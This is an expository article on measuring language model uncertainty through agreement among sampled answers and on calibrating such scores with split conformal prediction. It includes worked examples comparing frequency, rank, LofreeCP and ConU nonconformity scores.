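# Agreement Between Sampled Answers and Conformal Prediction in Language Model Uncertainty

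## Two ways to measure a language model's uncertainty

A large language model is a program that answers questions by generating text, and its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that looks for numbers that distinguish the two, at least on average. One of the simplest for a language model is agreement, the share of its sampled answers to the same question that say the same thing. Much of the literature calls it self-consistency. If a model is asked a question twenty times, a city named in nineteen of the answers is more likely to be correct than one named in only seven.

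Agreement takes little computation and works on any model that accepts a question and returns text. But the number has no fixed meaning, so an agreement of 0.8 does not imply an 80% chance of being right. Conformal prediction, a statistical procedure, can make up for this. It takes a rough measure of how well an answer fits a question, tests that measure on questions with known answers, and returns a set of candidate answers that contains a correct one at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%.

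### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. A sampling routine then picks one token and appends it, and the step repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer s to a question x is therefore a product over its tokens:

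p(s | x) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)

A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. The routine raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches 0, the likelier token's probability approaches 1. Always picking the likeliest token is called greedy decoding, and it gives essentially one answer per question. At any temperature above 0, two runs can pick different tokens early on and end with different answers.

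Sampled answers to the same question sometimes differ only in wording and sometimes in substance. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations. Repeated sampling is a natural way to catch them because the answer changes when only the random seed is different.

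### Majority voting

The best-known use of repeated sampling set out to improve answers, and the uncertainty estimate was a by-product. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, started from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. Instead of decoding one chain greedily, they sampled many, discarded the reasoning, and kept the final answer that occurred most often. With m sampled answers a₁, …, aₘ, the chosen answer is

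argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, each sample has one vote.

In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out how far apart the stops are. Greedy decoding gave 40 miles because it didn't subtract the last 15. Two of the sampled chains subtracted the distances in different orders and both reached the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while incorrect chains tend to reach different answers.

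The gains were large for the models of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model had assigned to the sampled text, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%. The weighting did not help because these probabilities were nearly the same for all the sampled solutions, right or wrong. Voting also can't select an answer that none of the samples contain. The smaller UL2-20B model scored 0.0% on a task of joining the last letters of words, both with and without voting.

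In additional studies on GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that the percentage of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and they suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence. However, their method needs answers that a program can compare exactly. They extracted the number after the words "The answer is", which works for arithmetic but fails when a correct answer can be worded in several ways.

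### Semantic entropy

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but counting them as different strings would make the model look undecided. Sorting the samples into answer groups avoids this. An answer group holds all the sampled answers to one question that count as the same answer. Exact matching is enough for numbers and multiple-choice letters. For sentences, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping by meaning and then measuring how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups.

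Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as having the same meaning if, in the context of the question, each entails, or implies, the other. They test this with a smaller language model trained to recognise entailment. The algorithm compares each sampled answer in turn with one member of every existing group. It adds the answer to a group if the two entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand to check the classifier, which was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, which asks about a supplied passage.

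The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and the semantic entropy of the question is the entropy of that distribution:

SE(x) = − Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x), with p(c | x) = Σ_{s in c} p(s | x)

Entropy is 0 when all the probability lies in one group and grows as the probability spreads across groups. Kuhn and colleagues use the capital of France to show how grouping answers by meaning changes the entropy. If the possible answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the entropy (in natural logarithms) is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group with probability 0.9.

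Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities. For these models, Farquhar and colleagues use discrete semantic entropy, which replaces p(c | x) with the fraction of samples that fall into group c. If ten samples split 7, 2 and 1, the fractions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 0.80. The agreement on the leading answer is the largest fraction, 0.7. Both measures are therefore computed from the same counts. Entropy is a single number for the whole question, whereas agreement can be computed for each answer group as its share of the samples, and these shares are needed to choose between candidate answers.

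Both groups of experiments measured success with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. With ten samples per question from a 30-billion-parameter model, Kuhn and colleagues obtained 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the samples fell into an average of 1.89 distinct groups when the model answered correctly and 3.89 when it did not. Raising the temperature made the samples more varied but less accurate, and the AUROC was highest at an intermediate temperature of 0.5.

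Farquhar and colleagues repeated the exercise over 30 combinations of models and tasks, again with ten samples, and reported an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. The discrete version did about as well as the full one and needs only the text of the answers. In one failure they describe, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The grouping step put these answers into separate groups, so the entropy came out high even though the answers didn't conflict. Every method that counts agreement depends on a grouping rule, and mistakes in the grouping can make its uncertainty estimate wrong.

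### Agreement is not a probability of being right

A good AUROC shows that a score puts answers in roughly the right order, but not that the score can be read as a probability. A confidence score is calibrated if about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. A score can order answers well and still be badly calibrated, since halving every value changes the calibration but not the AUROC.

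*Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, by Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), is the broadest study of how well agreement is calibrated. They drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4 from eleven models on nine reasoning datasets, and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the confidence. They also tried an entropy measure and the gap between the top two answers, with similar results. They mainly evaluated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. They compared agreement with methods that derived confidence from the model's token probabilities or asked the model to state or judge its own confidence, but for the openly available models they compared it only with token probabilities.

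| Model | Brier score, agreement | Brier score, best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.271 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.252 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.183 | 0.324 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Olmo-7B | 0.202 | 0.514 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.478 |
| Olmo-7B, instruction-tuned, then trained on human preferences | 0.268 | 0.523 |

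Agreement scored better than the other methods in every row of the table. Giving a confidence of 0.5 for every answer always produces a Brier score of exactly 0.25. Most of the agreement scores are better than that, some only slightly, and the last one is worse. Both Mistral-7B and Olmo-7B had worse Brier scores after instruction tuning, which is part of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on human preferences made Olmo's worse again, although Lyu and colleagues warn that this last comparison rests on one pair of models. Having the model write out an explanation before the answer helped, mainly for the larger models. All of these models are now several generations old, so the figures are better evidence for the general pattern than for any system in current use.

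More recent work suggests that the problem persists in stronger models and can be severe on hard questions. The audit *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The model's agreement averaged 0.89 and was at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, but 48% of those answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). A smaller model in the same audit agreed with itself less often, and its agreement was a better guide to which answers were correct. Most of gpt-4.1's agreement scores were so close to the maximum that they did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

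Agreement between samples misses the errors a model makes consistently. If its training data contain a common misconception, every sample may repeat it, and neither the vote nor the entropy will reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not address this case. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested for it by comparing an answer with three further samples on 100 TriviaQA questions. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors. These counts are far too small to give a reliable rate, but they show that unanimous errors occur even on short factual questions. The AUROC of agreement was 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for the other, close to what Farquhar and colleagues had found,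 though using more than three extra samples might raise it.

Agreement between sampled answers helps predict whether an answer is correct, but the relation varies with the model, its training and the difficulty of the questions. An agreement of 0.8 therefore has no fixed probability of correctness attached to it. One can estimate that probability for a given model and kind of question by using questions with known answers.

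### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses such questions. It takes a pair (x, y), a question and a candidate answer, and for a new question it returns a prediction set, which contains the candidates that pass a calibrated threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit the basic theorem to Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders. The most common version is split conformal prediction, named for keeping the calibration data separate from the data used to build or tune the model. It has four steps.

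1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger when the candidate y fits the question x worse. For a model that sorts images into classes, a usual choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to class y. For sampled answers, the score can be any number that rises as a candidate's support among the samples falls.
2. Take a calibration set of n questions with known answers and compute the score of the correct answer to each one. This gives n numbers, s₁ to sₙ.
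3. Sort them from smallest to largest and take the k-th as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the target error rate, the miss rate that the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

Step 2 uses only the correct answers. The procedure uses their scores to find how badly a correct answer can score, and sets the threshold high enough to include all but a fraction α of cases. The "+ 1" in step 3 counts the new question as one more member of the group. It matters most when n is small. With 8 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the formula gives k = 9, but there is no ninth score. The only safe threshold is then infinite, so the prediction set has to include every possible answer.

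For a language model, step 2 also needs a correctness test, a fixed rule for deciding whether a sampled answer counts as correct given the reference answer. For example, Kuhn and colleagues accepted an answer if a standard measure of its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3. The test can be lenient or strict, but it must stay the same throughout, because the procedure's guarantees about "correct" answers depend on that test's definition of correct.

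What it promises is coverage. The coverage of a prediction set procedure is how often its sets contain a correct answer, and the theorem states that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is a new question, Y its correct answer and C(X) the prediction set. This is marginal coverage, which means that the probability averages over all the questions that might come up and over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn. With α = 0.10, at least nine in ten sets will contain a correct answer on average, though the rate may be higher on easy questions and lower on hard ones.

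The theorem makes no assumption about the quality of the model or the score. Its main condition is that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, point out that this is weaker than the usual assumption of independent draws from one distribution. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable because every order is equally probable, but they are not independent, since an ace on the first draw makes another ace less likely. The condition would hold if someone shuffled one large pool of questions and set some aside for calibration. It would fail if the calibration questions came from a trivia quiz and the users then asked about medicine.

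Coverage by itself is easy to get, because a procedure that always returned every possible answer would never miss. The other half of any evaluation is therefore the average set size, the number of answers in the prediction set averaged over the test questions:

average set size = (|C(x₁)| + … + |C(xₘ)|) / m

for m test questions. Between two procedures with the same coverage, the one with smaller sets usually tells the user more. Angelopoulos and Bates add that the smallest average is not automatically the best outcome, since one also wants the sets to be small on easy questions and large on hard ones.

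A bad score makes the prediction sets larger. If the scores were random noise, the procedure would still reach 90% coverage, as the theorem guarantees, but only by returning enough randomly chosen answers to include a correct one that often. This is why Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

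### A calibration with 99 questions

Suppose a user has 99 calibration questions and samples 20 answers to each from a language model. For each question, the user groups the samples by answer and ranks the groups by size, so that the most frequent answer has rank 1. A candidate answer's nonconformity score is its rank. The user then records the rank of the correct answer to each calibration question, with the following results.

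| Rank of the correct answer | Questions | Places in the sorted list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 1 to 70 |
| 2 | 22 | 71 to 92 |
| 3 | 7 | 93 to 99 |

With a target error rate of 0.10, k = ⌈100 × 0.90⌉ = 90. The 90th smallest score is in the second row, so the threshold is 2. The prediction set for each new question contains the two most frequent answers.

Suppose the user now asks for the capital of Australia, and 13 of the 20 samples answer Canberra, 5 answer Sydney and 2 answer Melbourne. The set is {Canberra, Sydney}. If all 20 had answered Canberra, the set would hold only one answer because there would be no second candidate. If the samples were unanimous on 30 of 100 test questions and formed at least two answer groups on each of the others, the average set size would be (30 × 1 + 70 × 2) / 100 = 1.7.

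Majority voting would have been right on 70 of the same 99 calibration questions. The conformal threshold does not improve that first guess, but it sets how many of the top answers to include for a given error rate. At α = 0.30, k is 70, the threshold is 1, and the procedure returns only the majority answer. At α = 0.05, k is 95 and the set grows to three answers.

The example is also rather crude. Because the ranks take only three values, any target error rate from 0.08 to just under 0.30 gives the same set of two answers. Someone who asked for 80% coverage would get about 92%, with larger sets than they needed. Ranks also ignore group sizes, so splits of 19 to 1 and 11 to 9 both produce a set of two, although the runner-up is a far more serious candidate in the second case. Finally, the correct answer appeared among the 20 samples for all 99 questions. Real models often fail to produce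 it, and then no threshold on the rank can include it in the set.

A better score would still only order the candidates, as agreement does, and conformal prediction would still set the cut-off. Calibration doesn't treat a share of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right, so the guarantee holds even if a model's samples agree too readily. If agreement ranks the correct answers to the calibration questions far down the list, the cut-off will move down and the user will get longer sets.

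## Turning sampled answers into a nonconformity score

The rank in the 99-question example is one of several nonconformity scores based on agreement. To compute any of them, the user draws K answers to a question, groups them, and counts the answers in each group. A formula then turns the counts into a score for each candidate answer. Calibration questions and new questions have to go through the same steps. If a user grouped the calibration answers by exact match and the later ones by meaning, the two sets of scores would not be comparable and the conformal guarantee would no longer hold.

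A model might answer a question ten times, giving A five times, B three times and C twice, when the correct answer is B. The answers have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so majority voting would wrongly return A. The user needs only the score of B if this is a calibration question, but the scores of all three answers if it is a new question.

### Grouping the answers

Parsing suits answers with a fixed form, such as numbers, dates and multiple-choice letters. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes the usual steps. A program reads the answer as a number, date or identifier, standardises its units and spacing, and writes it in one format, so that "42.0" and "42" become the same string. Answers that the program can't read go into a class for invalid answers, which needs care because five unreadable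 answers may have nothing in common and still form the largest group.

In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) apply a similar rule to short trivia answers. They cut each answer at the first comma, full stop or line break, convert it to lower case, remove articles and punctuation, and count only identical strings as the same answer. Such rules take little compute and always give the same result, but they count paraphrases as different answers. *Anchor and Check* (2026), which compares answers across prompts and models, uses exact matching as its main rule for short text and repeats two of its tasks with an entailment rule to test how much the results depend on that choice.

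Embedding similarity can group answers that have no fixed form. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program links two answers if the cosine of the angle between their vectors exceeds a threshold, and every connected cluster of answers becomes a group. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, includes this option and tunes the threshold to maximise the AUROC. Raising the threshold produces more groups, each narrower in meaning. Two answers whose similarity is well below the threshold can still end up in the same group if both are linked to a third. Answers that differ only in a year or a digit may also have nearly the same vector.

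The two-way entailment test that Kuhn and colleagues introduced is stricter, since each answer has to imply the other. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses a small classifier for the test and, in some of its runs, cuts each pair of answers to 100 tokens, so later differences can't affect the grouping. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) instead uses a language model, which receives the question and two answers and replies with "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Both keep Kuhn and colleagues' shortcut of comparing a new answer with only one member of each group, so the groups can depend on the order of the samples. Ten answers that all differ in meaning still take 45 comparisons in two directions each, or 90 calls to the classifier.

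A language model can also read all the sampled answers at once and group them. *Calibrated?* (2026) does this for open-ended medical questions. Its prompt asks the model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. Two different drugs from the same class fit both instructions. The paper acknowledges that several groupings can be valid, depending on the level of abstraction, and argues that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. A prediction set needs more than that, because the grouping determines what counts as one answer in the set, and the name of a drug class tells a doctor less than the name of a drug.

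Mouzouni describes a mixed approach in which a cheap model shortens each response to its core answer and a parser or embedding model then groups the answers. The shortening step can misread or truncate an answer, so Mouzouni recommends checking a sample of its output by hand.

None of the methods for free text is clearly the most accurate. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several of them with groupings made by a human rater. Across its six figures for similarity to the human groupings, two-way entailment judged by a language model scored 0.71 to 0.86, entailment judged by a smaller classifier scored 0.61 to 0.89, and a clustering of embeddings scored 0.60 to 0.88. Each of the three did best on at least one figure. Mouzouni advises parsing wherever the task allows it and using a language model only where nothing else works.

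### When the groups are wrong

A grouping rule that merges too little splits the support for an answer across several groups. If one of the three B answers has an unusual wording and ends up alone, the counts change from 5, 3 and 2 to 5, 2, 2 and 1, and the main B group ties with C. Splitting can also change the winner. Suppose a model words the correct answer in three ways, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and always words a wrong answer identically, with a probability of 0.40. The wrong answer will usually win a vote over strings, even though the correct answer has a total probability of 0.60 and will usually win a vote over meanings.

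Mouzouni measured how much grouping reduces the size of the prediction sets, using GPT-4.1, ten samples per question and a target error rate of 0.10. On a multiple-choice film recommendation task, ranking the raw strings gave sets averaging 1.81 answers, and matching each response to one of the options first reduced this to 1.10. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.11. Differences in wording alone made the sets this much larger, even though these tasks have a short list of options.

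Merging too much gives an answer support it doesn't have. If the rule puts B and C together, the counts become 5 and 5, and the correct answer appears to have as much support as A. If it puts A and B together, the counts become 8 and 2, and the larger group contains both correct and incorrect answers. A prediction set containing that group might count as a success even though the user sees A. Choosing one answer to represent each group and applying the correctness test only to that answer can prevent this.

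According to Mouzouni, grouping errors leave coverage intact and make the sets larger. This fairly describes what happens when a rule splits the correct answer's group. But wrongly merging groups leaves fewer of them and can make the sets smaller, and coverage then applies to groups whose answers don't all mean the same thing.

The most extreme merge puts all the wrong answers in one group, as happens in two of Mouzouni's five datasets. Unit tests label each program as a pass or a fail, and GPT-4.1 labels each answer to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, as correct or incorrect. Suppose the correct answer has 4 samples and three wrong answers have 3, 2 and 1. The correct answer ranks first of four before the merge but second of two after it, with 4 samples against 6. The labels also show which answers are correct, which a user normally doesn't know for a new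 question, so the results on both datasets provide little evidence about grouping by meaning.

Mouzouni also considers whether a model might favour its own family's answers when it groups them. GPT-4.1 labelled the TruthfulQA answers of Llama and Mistral models too, and coverage was similarly high for all three families. This is weak evidence of unbiased grouping, because calibration is supposed to deliver the target coverage even when the groups are poor.

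A wrong merge affects some scores more than others. *Anchor and Check* points out that a comparison with one fixed answer changes only if the merge involves that answer, whereas an entropy over ten samples can change through several groups at once. In the ten-sample example, merging A with C leaves B in second place with three of the ten samples, but the question's entropy falls by about 40% because there are now two groups instead of three.

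Mouzouni suggests some checks before relying on the counts. One is to resample the K answers, group them again and measure how well the two groupings agree on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Mouzouni asks for a score of at least 0.8. Another is to raise and lower the similarity threshold slightly and see whether the same group stays the largest. Mouzouni also suggests having a person read through some of the groups.

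*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes kernel language entropy, which measures uncertainty without grouping the answers. It gives each pair of answers a graded similarity and computes an entropy from all the similarities. But like semantic entropy, it produces one number per question rather than one for each candidate answer.

### Scores that use only the counts

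The most direct score is one minus the frequency. If n_y of the K samples fall into the group of answer y, then

s(x, y) = 1 − n_y / K

In the example, A scores 0.5, B 0.7 and C 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 keeps every answer given by at least three of the ten samples. If all ten samples differ, the prediction set is empty. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), a method that uses the size of a prediction set to decide whether to pass a question to another model, adopts this score because it needs no token probabilities and can reuse the samples already drawn for majority voting.

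In the same notation, the rank score from the 99-question example is

s(x, y) = 1 + the number of groups with more samples than the group of y

B has rank 2. Mouzouni uses this score in the main experiments and breaks ties between equally large groups at random. The set always includes the most frequent answer as long as the threshold is at least 1.

The cumulative score, or preceding mass, adds up the frequencies of all the higher-ranked groups:

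s(x, y) = Σ n_g / K, over all groups g ranked above y

An answer's score is the fraction of samples that gave answers ranked above it. If A accounts for 50% of the samples and B for 30%, then A scores 0, B scores 0.5, and C, the next answer, scores 0.8. Unlike the rank, this score distinguishes a split of 19 to 1 from one of 11 to 9. The runner-up scores 0.95 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, so a threshold of 0.7 would keep it only in the second. However, the most frequent answer always scores 0, whether it came from all the samples or barely a third of them.

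Mouzouni defines a version that includes the answer's own frequency, which raises B's score from 0.5 to 0.8. This version needs a different selection rule. A unanimous answer scores 1.0, the worst possible value, so keeping only answers that score at or below the threshold could exclude those with the most support. Mouzouni instead adds groups from most to least frequent until their combined frequency reaches the threshold.

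A third version comes from adaptive prediction sets, a method that Romano, Sesia and Candès developed for ordinary classifiers. It adds a random fraction of the answer's own frequency to the preceding mass, so B's score falls somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8. The formula in Mouzouni's paper adds the random part to a sum that already includes the answer's full frequency. Taken literally, it would give B a score between 0.8 and 1.1. Starting the sum from the preceding mass corrects this. The random part separates tied scores but contains no information about which answer is better.

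### Ties, and the number of samples that would remove them

Frequencies often tie because they can take few values. With 20 samples, an answer that appears at all has a frequency of 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. Su and colleagues calibrated on 5,000 TriviaQA questions. At 20 samples per question, up to 250 questions on average would share each possible value.

A threshold can't separate equal scores, so coverage can overshoot the target, as it did with the ranks in the 99-question example. But the same ties put every wrong answer whose score equals the threshold into a prediction set.

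Su and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten samples per question. "Big Bill Broonzy" and "Joan Rivers", which answer different questions, both score 0.6, while "Bill Boonzy" and "Sir William Rockington", which answer the same question, both score 0.7. A reader can easily see that "Bill Boonzy" is a misspelling of the blues singer's name and the better candidate, but the two counts are equal and exact matching treats the misspelling as a separate answer.

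One might hope to avoid ties by drawing so many samples that the frequencies approach the model's actual probabilities. Su and colleagues prove a lemma on how many this would take. If an answer has probability p, its frequency over m independent samples has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1/(2√m). By the normal approximation, the frequency lies within ε of p at the chosen confidence level if u/(2√m) ≤ ε, where u is the matching quantile of the normal distribution, 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for m gives

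m ≥ (u / 2ε)²

For an error of at most one percentage point, ε is 0.01 and the formula gives (1.96 / 0.02)² = 98² = 9,604 samples for a single question. This is the worst case, but an answer with probability 0.9 would still need about 3,500. By the same formula, 30 samples estimate a probability of 0.5 to within 18 percentage points, and 10 samples to within 31.

Su and colleagues reply that conformal prediction needs only the ordering of the answers, not their probabilities. Doubling every score would also double the threshold, so the same answers would pass. They would also pass under any other transformation that keeps the scores in order. Frequencies therefore only have to rank answers roughly as the true probabilities would. To check this, Su and colleagues drew 20 samples for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from Llama-2-7b, a small open model from Meta, and found that more frequent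 answers had higher probabilities on average.

The argument removes the need for thousands of samples, but a handful can still rank answers in the wrong order. If two answers have true probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, ten samples will put the less likely one ahead about 28% of the time and produce a tie another 14% of the time. This noise doesn't reduce coverage, but it makes the prediction sets larger. The score also has to order answers well across questions, because the same threshold applies to all of them.

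### LofreeCP

Su and colleagues' method, LofreeCP (short for logit-free conformal prediction), keeps the frequency and adds two terms to break the ties. Its score is

s(x, y) = −F(y) + λ₁ H(x) − λ₂ S(y, y_top)

where F(y) is the frequency of the answer, H(x) the normalised entropy of the question, and S(y, y_top) the similarity of the answer to the most frequent one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the added terms count. Starting from −F instead of 1 − F makes no difference, since it shifts every score by the same amount.

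The normalised entropy is the entropy of the group frequencies divided by the logarithm of the number of samples:

H(x) = −Σ F(g) log F(g) / log K

The normalized entropy H is the entropy of the answer frequencies divided by the logarithm of the number of samples. It is 0 if all the samples agree and 1 if they all differ. For example, if ten samples give three distinct answers with frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.030 in natural logarithms and log 10 is 2.303, so H is about 0.45.

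The entropy term H separates questions whose top answers are equally frequent. Suppose the most frequent answer has five of ten samples on each of two questions. The other five samples split 4 and 1 on the first question and are all different on the second. One minus frequency is 0.5 for both, but H is 0.41 for the first and 0.65 for the second, so a positive λ₁ gives the second question's answer a worse score. Su and colleagues support using entropy with results from the same 2,000 TriviaQA questions, where the share of questions without a single correct sample rose with entropy.

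Entropy may not be the right way to break every such tie. In the example, the leading answer is only one sample ahead on the question with lower entropy and four ahead on the other, so a score based on the lead would reverse the order. If wrong lines of reasoning tend to scatter, as the hypothesis behind majority voting holds, five matching answers might deserve more trust when the alternatives are scattered. Tuning on the data can remove the entropy term by setting its weight, λ₁, to 0.

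The entropy term is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't change their order. It raises all their scores together, so fewer answers stay under the threshold when the samples are scattered. This conflicts with the aim of giving larger sets to harder questions.

The similarity term breaks ties within a question. Su and colleagues turn the answers into vectors with FastText, a tool that builds word vectors partly from fragments of words, and take the cosine between each answer and the most frequent one. When two less frequent answers have equal counts, the one closer to the most frequent answer gets the better score. For example, if "Big Bill Broonzy" were the most frequent answer, "Bill Boonzy" would score better than "Sir William Rockington". The term gives partial credit to a variant spelling that a better grouping rule would have merged with the most frequent answer. It is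 less helpful when the most frequent answer is wrong, because it then favours answers that resemble the mistake.

In Su and colleagues' ten-sample illustration, adding only the entropy leaves some ties, and adding both terms leaves none. Frequency alone also produced the largest prediction sets in their tests. They chose the weights by trying values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on a validation set, separate from the calibration and test questions. Their pseudocode gives the frequency a plus sign, which would favour rare answers, so the formula with the minus sign is the one to follow. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) later reused the idea, with a lower score for answers that are frequent and close to the most frequent one.

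The coverage theorem holds for any score, so adding terms doesn't put coverage at risk. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) relies on this for a score that combines answer frequency with signals from the model's internal layers. Strictly, the user must fix the weights without looking at the calibration data for the theorem to apply. LofreeCP's choice of weights depends partly on the calibration set, because it uses that set to compute a threshold for each pair of weights before testing the pair on the validation questions. With thousands of calibration questions and two weights, the effect is probably small.

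### ConU

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, compare each answer with all the groups instead of only the largest. Their score is

s(x, y) = 1 − λ F(y) − (1 − λ) · (1/G) · Σ S(y, g) F(g)

where G is the number of groups and the sum runs over all of them. They set λ to 0.5, so that the answer's own frequency and its weighted similarity to the groups count equally. To measure similarity they use a cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together and returns a single number for how similar they are. The method needs only the text of the answers, although Mouzouni describes it as relying on token probabilities.

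The sum includes the answer's own group, to which it has a similarity of about 1, so the answer's frequency enters the formula twice. Similarity to a large group counts for more than similarity to a small one. If two answers to the same question have equal frequencies, the one closer in meaning to the rest of the samples gets the lower score.

Dividing by G affects the comparison between questions. Of the two questions where the leading answer had five of ten samples, one had three groups and the other had six. If answers from different groups have no similarity, the leading answer scores 0.67 with three groups and 0.71 with six. ConU therefore treats scattered samples as a sign of uncertainty, as LofreeCP does, but without an entropy term or a second weight to tune.

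In ConU, Wang, Duan and colleagues count a sample as correct if its similarity to the reference answer reaches 0.7. When several samples for a calibration question are correct, they record the score of the one most similar to the reference. Mouzouni instead records the best rank that any acceptable answer achieves. The two rules give different results if the program puts equivalent correct answers in separate groups. Suppose the reference is "Paris", and the program has put six samples that say "It's Paris" in one group and one that says "Paris" in another. Mouzouni's rule uses the group of six, while ConU's uses the single sample, which has a higher nonconformity score and so tends to push the threshold up. ConU's rule is conservative because it calibrates the sets to contain one particular correct sample when any correct sample would be enough.

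### The ten samples under each score

Applying the two methods with similarity terms to the ten samples requires some assumptions. Let the similarity be 0.6 between A and B, 0.2 between A and C, 0.3 between B and C, and 1 between an answer and its own group. In practice, FastText and a cross-encoder would give different values, but using the same values for both methods makes the scores easier to follow. Let λ₁ be 1 and λ₂ be 0.25 or 0.5 for LofreeCP, and let λ be 0.5 for ConU.

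| Score | A, five samples | B, three samples (correct) | C, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus frequency | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Preceding mass | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Preceding mass plus own frequency | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| LofreeCP, λ₂ = 0.25 | −0.053 | −0.003 | 0.197 |
| LofreeCP, λ₂ = 0.5 | −0.053 | −0.153 | 0.147 |
| ConU | 0.630 | 0.740 | 0.835 |

With λ₂ = 0.25, B's LofreeCP score is −0.3 + 0.447 − 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.003. For ConU, B's frequency-weighted similarities sum to 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66. Dividing by the number of groups, three, gives 0.22, so the ConU score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.74.

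Numbers in different rows aren't comparable, because each score has its own threshold. The prediction set includes B if the threshold is at least 0.7 for one minus frequency, or at least 0.74 for ConU. Which score gives smaller sets depends on how each one orders correct and incorrect answers across many questions, so we can't tell from a single question.

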